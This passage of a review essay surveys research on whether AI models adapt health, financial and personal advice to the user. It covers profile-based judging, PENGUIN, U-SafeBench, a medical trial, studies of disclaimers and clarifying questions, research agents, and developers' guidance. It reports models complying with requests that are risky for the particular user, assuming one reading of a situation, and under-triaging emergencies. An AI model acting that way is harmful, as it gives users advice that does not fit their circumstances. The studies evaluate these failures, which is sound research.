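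The remaining gap may exist because the other nine items matter, or because the models made poor use of the five they received. The judge's instructions may also have contributed, since they allowed o3 to score advice to highly vulnerable users one point lower than the rest of the rubric suggested, and advice to users with low vulnerability one point higher. A one-point deduction could account for the whole gap left in finance and all but 0.3 to 0.4 points of the gap in health. It would explain only about half of the original two-point drop, so the finding that ratings fall for vulnerable users is more secure than the finding that five facts are not enough.

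The most serious limitation is that no clinicians or financial advisers checked o3's ratings. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge this, describe the study as exploratory and trust the direction of the effect more than its size. They also treat the similar results across models and topics as preliminary evidence that o3 is a reliable judge. That evidence is weak because o3 rated every reply, so any bias it had would also appear across models and topics. The study covered only 48 questions and single replies, with no follow-up questions or stored memory.

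### Real users and their earlier conversations

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same rubric to real conversations. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. For 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation. One model compiled those facts into a profile, and another, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated each conversation with and without the profile.

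With the profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk (3 or below) rose from 29% to 44% in India, 26% to 43% in Brazil, 38% to 52% in Nigeria and 37% to 51% in Pakistan. About a quarter of the conversations that were rated low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it. Only 6% to 10% of those rated high-risk without it became low-risk, so random variation in the judge's scores is unlikely to explain the increase.

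Risk ratings changed most for fitness advice. The judge rated 28% to 38% of fitness conversations high-risk without user profiles, depending on the country, and 55% to 68% with them. Questions about symptoms and existing illnesses already looked risky, so their ratings changed less. An exercise plan probably looks harmless until the judge learns that the user has recently had surgery. If so, a model that asks about health only when the user mentions a symptom would miss many cases where health matters.

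This study replaces invented clients with real ones, but the ratings still come from an AI judge. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without a profile and found a specific fault in each. That check did not cover conversations rated high-risk only with the profile. The sample consists of crowdworkers, and the conversations with usable histories were already riskier than average.

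It is also uncertain what information ChatGPT had in each conversation. The profile contains what a user had told it earlier, but the histories go back to December 2022, when ChatGPT did not carry memories between chats. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in the high-risk cases they examined, the user had usually disclosed the crucial fact. Sometimes the user had done so in the same conversation, so the model had the information and failed to act on it.

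### Giving the model the profile

A context-aware rating can show that advice is unsafe for someone, but not whether the model would have given safer advice if it had known more about that person. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called PENGUIN, in which the judge always sees the user's profile but the model sees it only some of the time.

PENGUIN has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, money, careers and relationships. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each scenario combines a question with up to ten facts about the user, such as age, job, health, history of self-harm and current emotion. In one scenario, a 23-year-old with anxiety asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. The model answers each question twice, once without the facts about the user and once with them.

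GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well they suited the user, and the safety score is the average of the three. Across six models, this score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it, which the researchers report as a 43.2% increase. That percentage overstates the effect because the scale starts at 1, and the gain of 1.2 points is 30% of the scale's range. The judge is better validated than in the Kempermann study, since its scores correlated at 0.92 with human ratings on 350 cases.

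A chatbot rarely starts with ten facts about its user, so Wu and colleagues also built RAISE, a method for deciding what to ask. Beforehand, a search program tries different orders of questions on sample scenarios and stores the orders that lead to the safest replies. When a user asks a question, RAISE finds similar stored scenarios and uses their orders as a guide. After each answer from the user, the model checks whether it has enough information to reply safely and asks for another fact if it doesn't.

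Letting the models ask questions until they judged that they knew enough raised the average score from 2.86 to 3.56. Having them ask in the planned order raised it to 3.77, a total improvement of 31.6%, with an average of 2.7 questions per user. That is about three quarters of the gain from giving models the whole profile, although the two experiments had slightly different starting scores. Most of the improvement came from asking questions, since the order added only 0.21 points on average and almost nothing for DeepSeek-7B, one of the six models.

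These results suggest that a model can learn much of what it needs from a few questions. However, the simulated users always knew the answer and gave it truthfully. RAISE also treated every fact as equally easy to obtain, although it is harder to ask someone whether they have ever harmed themselves than to ask their age. Finally, RAISE chooses from ten fixed categories, so a general question about health might not lead the user to mention a blood thinner.

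### Models that know the user and comply anyway

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which tests whether a model acts on a user profile it already has. The benchmark has 157 short profiles, most of them describing medical conditions or criminal records. It pairs these with 1,507 instructions that would be harmless from most people but are risky from that user. For example, a user who is pregnant or has an alcohol use disorder might ask to buy beer. The safety score is the share of these instructions that the model refuses. Another 429 instructions come with a harmless profile, such as that of a healthy adult, to check that the model doesn't refuse everyone.

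In early 2025, the average safety score of 18 models was 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 63.8%, while GPT-4o scored 31.9% and GPT-4o mini 7.4%. Three of the 18 were Llama Guard models, which classify harmful content rather than give advice, and without them the average was 21.3%. Models refused 43% of the risky questions but only 10% of the risky tasks, such as shopping. When the researchers had each model list what it should avoid for the user before replying, Claude's score rose to 83.5%, but the average without the Llama Guard models rose only to 28.0%.

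A low score here shows that giving a model the user's context does not guarantee that the model will use it, which may help explain the gap that remained after five facts in the Kempermann study. The score does not measure applicability uncertainty, because the model already has the relevant facts. The benchmark also counts only refusal as safe, which is a crude standard. Someone with depression who asks for the ingredients of a margarita might be better served by a brief warning or a question. The researchers also cut replies off at 100 tokens, which could remove a later warning. When the profile describes a conviction for arson, the danger is mainly to other people, so the test no longer measures whether advice suits the user.

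All of these models are now old, and no results for 2026 models on U-SafeBench appear to have been published, so the nearest evidence comes from other studies. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) compares eight models that can interpret images, with and without the user's background. All eight scored much higher with the background, and without it they tended to give stock advice to see a professional. So these models use personal facts, at least when the facts are in the prompt. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found no steady improvement across versions of ChatGPT. The share of health conversations rated high-risk without a profile rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. However, people may have asked newer models harder questions, and the study can't fully separate the effect of a model from the effect of the period in which people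 used it.

More context about the user can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how an assistant can mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one because the request seems to fit its stored memories of the user's life. A fact that should make the model more cautious about one request may make it less cautious about another.

### When people have to pass on the facts

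In all of these studies, a researcher or a program supplied the profile. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is a randomized trial in which the participants supplied the information themselves. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, imagined themselves in a scenario, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be causing the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

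When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions. A doctor normally draws out such details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral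 letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases.

Missing information was only one cause. The models mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation in 66% to 73% of cases. On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. Incomplete descriptions can help explain the first drop, but in the second, the model had already named a relevant condition and the participant did not choose it. Fuller descriptions might have reduced the second drop too, because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were right, and better information could have shortened the list.

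Some errors came from the models. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave part of a US phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency line to a participant in Britain. That number is right for people in Australia, so recommending it was a failure of fit, and the model could have avoided it by asking which country the user was in.

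Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how accurate current models are. Whether people now benefit more from better models is a separate question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also reports a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, which recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department for more than half of the emergencies. When friends or relatives in the scenario played down the symptoms, this extra context made the advice worse in borderline cases, where it often shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

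The trial also casts doubt on results from simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Across the ten scenarios, the simulated patients' accuracy at naming conditions was unrelated to the human participants' accuracy, and their accuracy at choosing a course of action was only weakly related. RAISE's average of 2.7 questions may therefore be too low for people who misunderstand a question or leave out half of the answer.

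### What the ratings measure besides fit

These designs vary different things, and each score includes more than whether the advice suits the user.

| Study | What varies | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kempermann and colleagues | Whether the judge sees the profile | Likelihood and severity of harm, safeguards |
| Wu and colleagues (PENGUIN) | Whether the model sees the profile | Sensitivity to risk, empathy, suitability |
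| In and colleagues (U-SafeBench) | Which user gives the instruction | Refusal or compliance |
| Bean and colleagues | Whether a person or the researchers describe the case | Relevant condition, right course of action |

A context-aware rating can fall because a fact about the user changes which advice is right, or because the same flaw would do this user more harm. Suppose a reply recommends ibuprofen but leaves out the maximum dose. That omission is a mistake for any user, and the model can correct it without personal facts. A judge may still rate the reply as more dangerous for a frail person who lives alone, because an overdose would be worse for them. Severity should affect how careful a model is and whether a question is worth asking, but it doesn't measure applicability uncertainty. The Kempermann rubric combines severity and fit, so part of the two-point drop may reflect higher stakes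 rather than worse fit.

Tone affects PENGUIN most directly, because empathy makes up a third of its score. When Wu and colleagues gave models one fact at a time, the user's emotion and mental health were among the facts that raised the score most. Such facts can change what is safe to say, but they also make it easier for a model to sound kind. A model can also seem to tailor its reply by mentioning the user's age and job without changing the recommendation. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, context made the most difference on two measures where a reply scores higher for connecting its advice to the user's situation. A model without the profile can hardly score well on these, even if its advice happens to suit the user.

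AI judges can also disagree about tone. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), several judges rated replies from models acting as therapists. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the replies an average of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. Claude took points off for breaking the rules of exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear, and GPT-5.4 mostly rewarded warmth. A study with only one of these judges could reach very different conclusions about the same replies, depending on which one it used.

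AI judges may also respond too little to context. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 AI judges altered definitions of safety that should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on a multilingual set of requests. Only about 5% changed. A judge this insensitive to context might give similar ratings with and without a profile, which would make the applicability problem look smaller than it is. The judges in the Kempermann and Roy Chowdhury studies did respond to profiles, but they may have overreacted to words such as "depression" or "debt". A useful control would be to add a profile that describes a vulnerable person but has no bearing on the question. If the ratings still fell, the judge would be reacting to the person's vulnerability and not to whether the advice suits them.

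Bean and colleagues avoided this problem by having doctors decide the right answers in advance, but they tested only ten scenarios. Larger studies can keep an AI judge and check it against experts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings with those of clinicians. In 4.5% of 1,350 comparisons, GPT-4o missed a high potential for harm that the clinician had flagged, and in 3.9% it flagged one that the clinician had not. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), clinicians reviewed replies on which two AI judges disagreed, as well as others selected without regard to any judge's verdict. Experts who reviewed paired ratings in this way could also record whether the profile changed which advice was right or only made a mistake more harmful.

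## Whether models tell users what their advice depends on

The AI judges in the profile studies could compare each reply with a description of the user. Users know far more about their own lives than the model does, so they can make that comparison themselves, but only if they can see from the reply which facts to check. For example, a reader with kidney disease can act on "not if you have kidney disease," but "ibuprofen may help" sounds just as cautious without showing that kidney disease matters.

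### A two-part test for expressions of doubt

A reply can express doubt through a probability, a hedge word, a generic disclaimer, a stated assumption, a stated condition or a clarifying question. We can test whether an expression of doubt helps users judge if the advice fits them by asking whether it names a fact about the user that would change the advice, and whether it disappears once the user supplies that fact. The table applies both questions to the adult who asks about ibuprofen for a sore back.

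| Expression | Example | Names a decision-changing fact? | Disappears once the user supplies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "I'm 80% sure this will suit you" | No | The figure may change, but the user doesn't know what to supply |
| Hedge word | "Ibuprofen may help" | No | No |
| Generic disclaimer | "Consult a professional before taking any medicine" | No | No |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming your kidneys are healthy, take one or two tablets" | Yes, if it is specific | Yes |
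| Stated condition | "Ask a doctor first if you have kidney disease" | Yes | Yes |
| Clarifying question | "Do you have kidney disease?" | Yes, if it asks about the right fact | Yes |

Suppose the user replies that a recent blood test showed healthy kidneys. A good model would stop mentioning kidneys and raise anything else that matters, such as blood thinners. But a model could keep saying "Consult a professional" in every later reply, even if the user pasted in a full medical history.

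If doubt persists after a user reveals more about themselves, that shows only that the doubt doesn't come from a missing fact about the user. The doubt can still be justified. "May help" is still accurate for a healthy adult, because some healthy adults get no relief from the tablets. An answer about life on Europa should still include "nobody knows", whatever the user reveals.

A sentence passes if it names a fact the advice depends on, whatever its grammatical form. The clarifying question "Would you prefer tablets or capsules?" fails because the answer has no bearing on whether the drug is safe. "Assuming you're otherwise healthy" is too broad, because someone whose diuretic keeps their blood pressure normal may consider themselves healthy, and the FDA tells people on diuretics to ask a doctor first. "Check with your pharmacist if you take blood thinners" resembles a disclaimer but passes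 because it names the fact. A condition like this is also more informative than an assumption, because readers learn what to do if the fact applies to them.

Researchers don't share a vocabulary for these forms. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) classify a reply as a "hedge" if it gives several answers that each depend on an uncertain fact. This is close to a set of stated conditions and very different from adding "may" or "possibly" to a sentence. A reply that listed separate advice for kidney patients, pregnant women and healthy adults would be a hedge in their sense even if it contained no such words.

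### Counting disclaimers

Generic disclaimers are the easiest kind of caveat to count, and one study found that they had almost disappeared from models' medical output. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, then searched the output for disclaimer phrases. The share of outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for text models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for models that interpret images.

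Other studies have found far more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found them in 83% of 250 text replies to questions about low back pain. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek included one every time. When the questions came with images, the share fell to 28%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included none. In *Assessing the Quality of AI Responses to Patient Concerns About Axial Spondyloarthritis*, which concerns an inflammatory disease of the spine, even the model with the fewest disclaimers added one to 37 of its 42 answers.

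So the near-disappearance of disclaimers from chatbot answers in 2025 does not hold for every medical question. The studies used different questions and models, and may have counted different sentences as disclaimers. A search for set phrases such as "I am not a doctor" would find fewer disclaimers than a reader who counted any suggestion to seek care.

Even an exact count of disclaimers would be a poor measure of whether advice fits the user. A reply that told everyone to take ibuprofen and ended with "this is not medical advice" would count as having a disclaimer, while one that specifically warned kidney patients but omitted the standard sentence might not, though it would be much more useful to the people at risk. Sharma and colleagues recommend disclaimers that adapt to the clinical context of each reply.

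Disclaimers could still be useful if models attached them mainly to their riskier replies. The evidence that models do this is mixed. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, although ten cases are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

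Reis and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* that warnings became more explicit as questions became more urgent. Between 88% and 89% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4o contained an explicit or urgent referral to a professional, compared with 74% from DeepSeek-V3. But a model can usually recognize urgency from what the user has written, such as a description of crushing chest pain. Adjusting a warning to symptoms in the prompt is easier than warning about an illness the prompt doesn't mention.

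### Recognizing a gap without asking about it

Clarifying questions are a better sign that a model has identified missing information. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested how often ten models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ask them when given 1,000 trivia questions from AmbigQA. Of these trivia questions, 575 were ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which film the user means.

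Most models identified 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when the researchers asked them whether a question was ambiguous. When the researchers asked for an answer instead, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

The title overstates how much the models "know." Most of them were noticeably worse at recognizing clear questions, and a model that called every question ambiguous would catch all 575 ambiguous ones. The comparison also depends on the instructions, because being told to answer a question is some reason not to reply with another one. The test does show that a model that can identify ambiguity when asked may not mention it unprompted.

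Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. If advice follows the same pattern, a chatbot that searches the web before answering might give better information about ibuprofen but be less likely to ask about the user's kidneys. Reading a drug label could instead make it more likely to ask, because the label lists the conditions it should ask about.

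Herlihy and colleagues suggest that training discourages chatbots from asking questions. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and a rater who sees a single reply will often prefer an answer over a clarifying question, because the rater never sees the better answer that the question would have led to. In the researchers' sample of 600 real queries, more than 23% lacked at least one important fact. In one, a user wrote that a friend "barely talks to me anymore." Even on these queries, GPT-4 most often answered directly.

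In a test with simulated users who wanted film recommendations, conversations that began with a few questions produced better recommendations, especially when the user's first message had revealed little. The questions were also shorter than direct answers. Direct answers were longest when the model had the least information about the user, because it added explanations and extra suggestions. But the simulated users always answered truthfully, while a real user may give up.

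Models do ask questions in some settings. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, older models interpreting hip X-rays often asked for details such as the patient's pain level or ability to walk. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 98% of its replies, and Claude and GPT-4o in about 61%. An X-ray without a medical history is obviously incomplete, while a question like "Should I take ibuprofen for my back?" seems complete. The 5% figure from trivia is therefore a poor estimate of how often models ask about health, and the X-ray figures are probably too high for everyday questions.

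### Advice that depends on one reading

A model that doesn't ask about the user's situation has to make assumptions about it. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this with 24 short accounts of social situations that could have several explanations. In one, a supervisor has been unusually cold in two meetings, and the user wonders whether they are overthinking it. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered all 24 in March 2025, giving 72 responses.

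In 63 of the 72, the model recommended an action that assumed one explanation was true. The researchers also found 63 responses that used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but still reached a single conclusion. In one, Gemini discussed whether a friend who had not repaid a debt was forgetful or avoiding the user, leaned towards one explanation, and recommended a direct but gentle conversation.

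Those hedge words fail the first part of the test because they give no information about what would favor one explanation over another. A stated condition would, such as "if she has repaid you promptly before, she has probably forgotten." The user could check that against their memory of the friendship, and the advice would change if the friend had a history of avoiding debts.

Yuan and colleagues report that only nine responses preserved the ambiguity, but their figures for individual models imply that at most three did, so the totals need some caution. Gemini gave presumptuous advice in all 24 of its responses, GPT-4o did so in 23, and Claude hedged around one conclusion in 22. At least 69 of the 72 responses therefore had one of these faults.

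One researcher did the coding, and some of the judgments are disputable. For example, a gentle conversation about the debt is reasonable whether the friend forgot or is avoiding the user, and it can help the user find out which. Advice that works under several explanations doesn't need to name them all. The finding is more worrying for advice that would be harmful under the wrong explanation, such as confronting a supervisor who is merely tired.

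### Research agents that ask, assume or proceed

Models released since then can also fill gaps by searching for information before they reply. In October 2026, Wen, Dong and colleagues, in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three deep research agents, which are AI systems that search in many steps and write long reports with citations. The researchers first collected 176 cases in which a real user had to add information to a failed query. Users had most often left out the scope, such as the period, place or population (45% of cases). They had also used vague terms (37%) and left out preferences about the answer (33%).

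These omissions resemble the three kinds of missing information described earlier. Missing scope is closest to "Who are you?", vague terms to "What do you mean?", and missing preferences to "What do you want?" The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three benchmarks and recorded whether each agent asked the user, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing. The table gives the range of results across the benchmarks when all three kinds were missing.

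| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than the other two models, but it asked for clarification mainly when a query lacked nearly all specific details. When a query lacked only its scope, meaning the population the answer should apply to, GPT-5.4 asked in fewer than 2% of runs. Missing scope is the omission most relevant to advice, because a query can be clear without stating whom the answer is for.

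When all three kinds of detail were missing, scores for how well the reports met the original request fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. The citations remained about as reliable as before. For GPT-5.4, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them was 71% with complete queries and 69% with incomplete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

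One query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for bleeding after tonsil removal. When the query didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote largely about people who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Someone caring for a child after a tonsillectomy could check every citation in that report without discovering that most of the patients in it had a different problem.

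In three of the four kinds of incomplete query, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that seemed unaware of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong. Their scores don't count the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that a reader can see it is wrong and try again. If the parent's report had said "I assume you mean bleeding from the lungs," the parent could have skipped the rest.

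The low rates of asking may partly reflect how these agents operate. The public version of DR Tulu cannot continue a conversation, so a question to the user would end the task without a report. A chatbot that asks a question only adds one more message to the conversation.

### Telling a model what it doesn't know

Litvak and Liu's Severance Problem study tested advice more directly. It gave models a list of personal categories marked "unknown." The name comes from the television series *Severance*, in which employees at work have no memory of their lives outside. Litvak and Liu argue that a model is in a similar position, because it has only the information in the conversation and no record of what kinds of facts are missing.

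Their requests range from what to have for dinner to dangerous plans. In one, a user who has drunk about a bottle of wine most nights for two years plans to stop completely on Monday. In another, a user wants help coming off antidepressants. For a question about marathon training, the facts listed in advance include free time and current fitness, which a personal answer should use or ask about. They also include a heart condition, which could change what is safe.

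The researchers tested every combination of request and invented person with four versions of the prompt. One had no personal information, one added the list of unknowns, one added a short summary of the person as stored memory, and one added both. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-5.2 judged harmful for the person described.

| Model | Neither | List | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
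| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 3.7% | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.3% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 17.0% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 10.3% | 11.7% | 9.0% |

For all five models, an empty list reduced harmful advice more than actual facts about the person did. The size of the improvement depends on which model judges the replies. GPT-5.2 found only a small improvement for Qwen, but Claude Sonnet 4, rating the same replies, found that Qwen's rate of harmful advice fell from 25% to 11%. The rubric also favors replies that ask questions, because it never counts a reply as harmful if it asks about the user's health and recommends nothing.

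Memory made every model's advice safer, though it also led replies to mention fewer missing facts. Some of that drop is appropriate, since a model given the user's age and main illness has less to ask about. But when the researchers added the list to the same memory, the average number of missing facts mentioned rose from 1.1–2.2 to 2.9–4.2. Models with memory alone had therefore failed to mention many of the facts they still lacked.

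In one example, the stored memory described Amara, a 28-year-old who clenches her jaw and sometimes feels tightness in her chest. When asked how to start training for a marathon, Claude Sonnet 4 with only the memory recommended running as a way to relieve stress and did not mention her chest. When it also had the list, it raised the chest tightness before recommending a plan. The memory included the chest tightness both times, so the list seems to help models use information they already have, in addition to helping them notice what is missing.

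Much of the list's effect may come from telling the model that something is missing and that it should ask, rather than from the particular categories. The prompt with the list also told the model to name what was unknown "briefly and ask if it matters," and the plain prompt did not. In a follow-up test with Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers replaced the six category names with meaningless labels such as "SLOT_1." Replies then mentioned an average of 5.6 missing facts, compared with 5.8 with the real names and 2.6 with the plain prompt.

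It is also hard to tell from the number of missing facts a reply mentions which facts they are. The share of the facts listed in advance that the reply asked about is a more useful measure. For Claude Sonnet 4, the list raised this share from 19% to 40%, but the model still did not ask about most of the facts that the researchers considered relevant.

Litvak and Liu also came close to applying the second part of the test. They took the questions in each of Claude's replies, supplied the answers from the person's profile and asked for a new reply. Usefulness rose from 3.24 to 3.51 on a five-point scale with the list, but fell slightly with the plain prompt, from 3.22 to 3.12. The average number of missing facts mentioned fell from 5.8 to 4.3. The published averages don't show whether the remaining 4.3 were new concerns or things the user had just explained. Only repeating what the user had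 explained would fail the test, so a future study would need to track each question.

### Signs of progress in health advice

Most of the models in these studies are at least a year old, and developers have since worked on this problem in health advice. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which the company released to free users in May, has become better at asking for relevant context. To test this, OpenAI had physicians write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all.

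The reviewers found that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely to reply without seeking necessary context than older models or the physicians who wrote replies. It was also less likely to give advice without adapting it to local healthcare. This is the best evidence so far that a widely used chatbot has improved at recognizing what it doesn't know about a user, and it comes from human experts rather than an AI judge.

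OpenAI does not give the rates, so the improvement could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 3%. The physicians also had to put everything into a written reply, whereas in a clinic they would ask one question, hear the answer and choose the next. Outperforming them on this task therefore doesn't mean that the model takes a better medical history. OpenAI reports only failures to ask, so it is also unclear how often the model asked for context it didn't need.

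OpenAI tracks progress with HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, including a group that tests whether models seek context. Physicians write separate grading criteria for each conversation, so a model can lose points for answering confidently when it should have asked for more information. This clearly improves on exam questions, which contain all the necessary details.

However, such benchmarks cover a narrow range of people. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from HealthBench and five other health benchmarks. Only 4.6% referred to people over 65 and 6.4% to children, while 89% came from adults or assumed a generic adult. A model that treats every user as a healthy working-age adult, without asking about their circumstances, will seldom be badly wrong about such a population.

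Rajkomar and colleagues also recorded whether each question needed clarification. They give "ibuprofen info" as an example of an ambiguous question and "ibuprofen dose for adults" as an example of a self-contained one. But an adult with kidney disease who asks the second question needs a different answer from a healthy adult, so a label for unclear wording will miss many questions whose answers depend on the user.

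### What developers ask of their models

The companies' written guidance has long distinguished between expressing doubt and asking questions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version had one default to "Express uncertainty" and another to "Ask clarifying questions when necessary."

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about what they are uncertain of, as part of honesty, and attend to the circumstances of the people affected, as part of care. A new subsection, "consider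 context carefully," covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

As summarized there, the new subsection is about using evidence the model already has. That would help Amara, whose chest tightness was in the stored memory. It would do less for the user who has never mentioned a kidney problem, because the model has no evidence of one. The instruction to attend to people's circumstances could cover that user, but only if the model detects that relevant information is missing.

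In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic makes a similar division. It treats calibrated confidence as part of honesty. Under helpfulness, it asks Claude to look for the needs behind a request and to seek clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous, and it counts needless caveats as a fault. Under this guidance, Claude could drop a generic disclaimer but should keep a necessary caveat such as "not if you have kidney disease."

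A model could follow either company's rule about clarifying ambiguity literally and still never ask about kidneys, because the ibuprofen question is not ambiguous. A more precise rule would require the model to ask, or to state a condition, whenever an unknown fact about the user could plausibly change the advice and the stakes justify the interruption.

Guidance also affects users only as far as models follow it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticizes many of its new examples because their answers are obvious, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. One such case is deciding which two or three of a drug label's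 warnings to mention.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well older models followed such documents. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement in a company's guidance, and AI judges decided whether the replies complied. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's Spec 79% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's 2023 constitution 84% of the time. OpenAI has since introduced its own test suite, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

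A high compliance score is good for users only if the guidance is right. The version of the Spec that Ahmed and colleagues tested included a statement on preventing imminent harm, under which models should acknowledge their lack of expertise, suggest safety precautions and give generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. The researchers read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had failed replies for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save a life and was more useful than the generic disclaimer the statement required.

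## Why readers trust fluent advice, and what hedges change

A warning about kidney disease protects only readers who notice it and take it seriously. Readers judge a reply partly by how it is written, and a language model's advice reads just as smoothly when it would harm the reader as when it would suit them. Experiments have measured how length, explanations and expressions of doubt change what readers believe, but nearly all of them concerned whether an answer was true rather than whether it suited the reader.

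### When easy reading feels like truth

*Processing fluency* is how easily a person takes in information. Text that is easy to read tends to feel true. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements, such as that Osorno is in Chile, in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People were more likely to call the easily read statements true. One explanation is that familiar statements are easy to process and often true, so ease is a reasonable clue for a reader who has no better one. A language model's text is fluent whether or not it is right, so ease is a poor clue to its accuracy.

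Several features of a chatbot's reply could raise trust in a similar way. Length makes a reply look thorough, and a smooth explanation makes the conclusion seem to follow. A confident tone suggests that someone has checked. A reply that mentions the reader's age or job seems written for them, even if everybody gets the same recommendation.

Reber and Schwarz changed only how easy the text was to read. The AI experiments described below add or remove content, so a reader who trusts a longer reply may be responding to its fluency, the apparent effort behind it or the extra evidence. These experiments show that adding or removing content affects trust, but they can't show that fluency is the reason.

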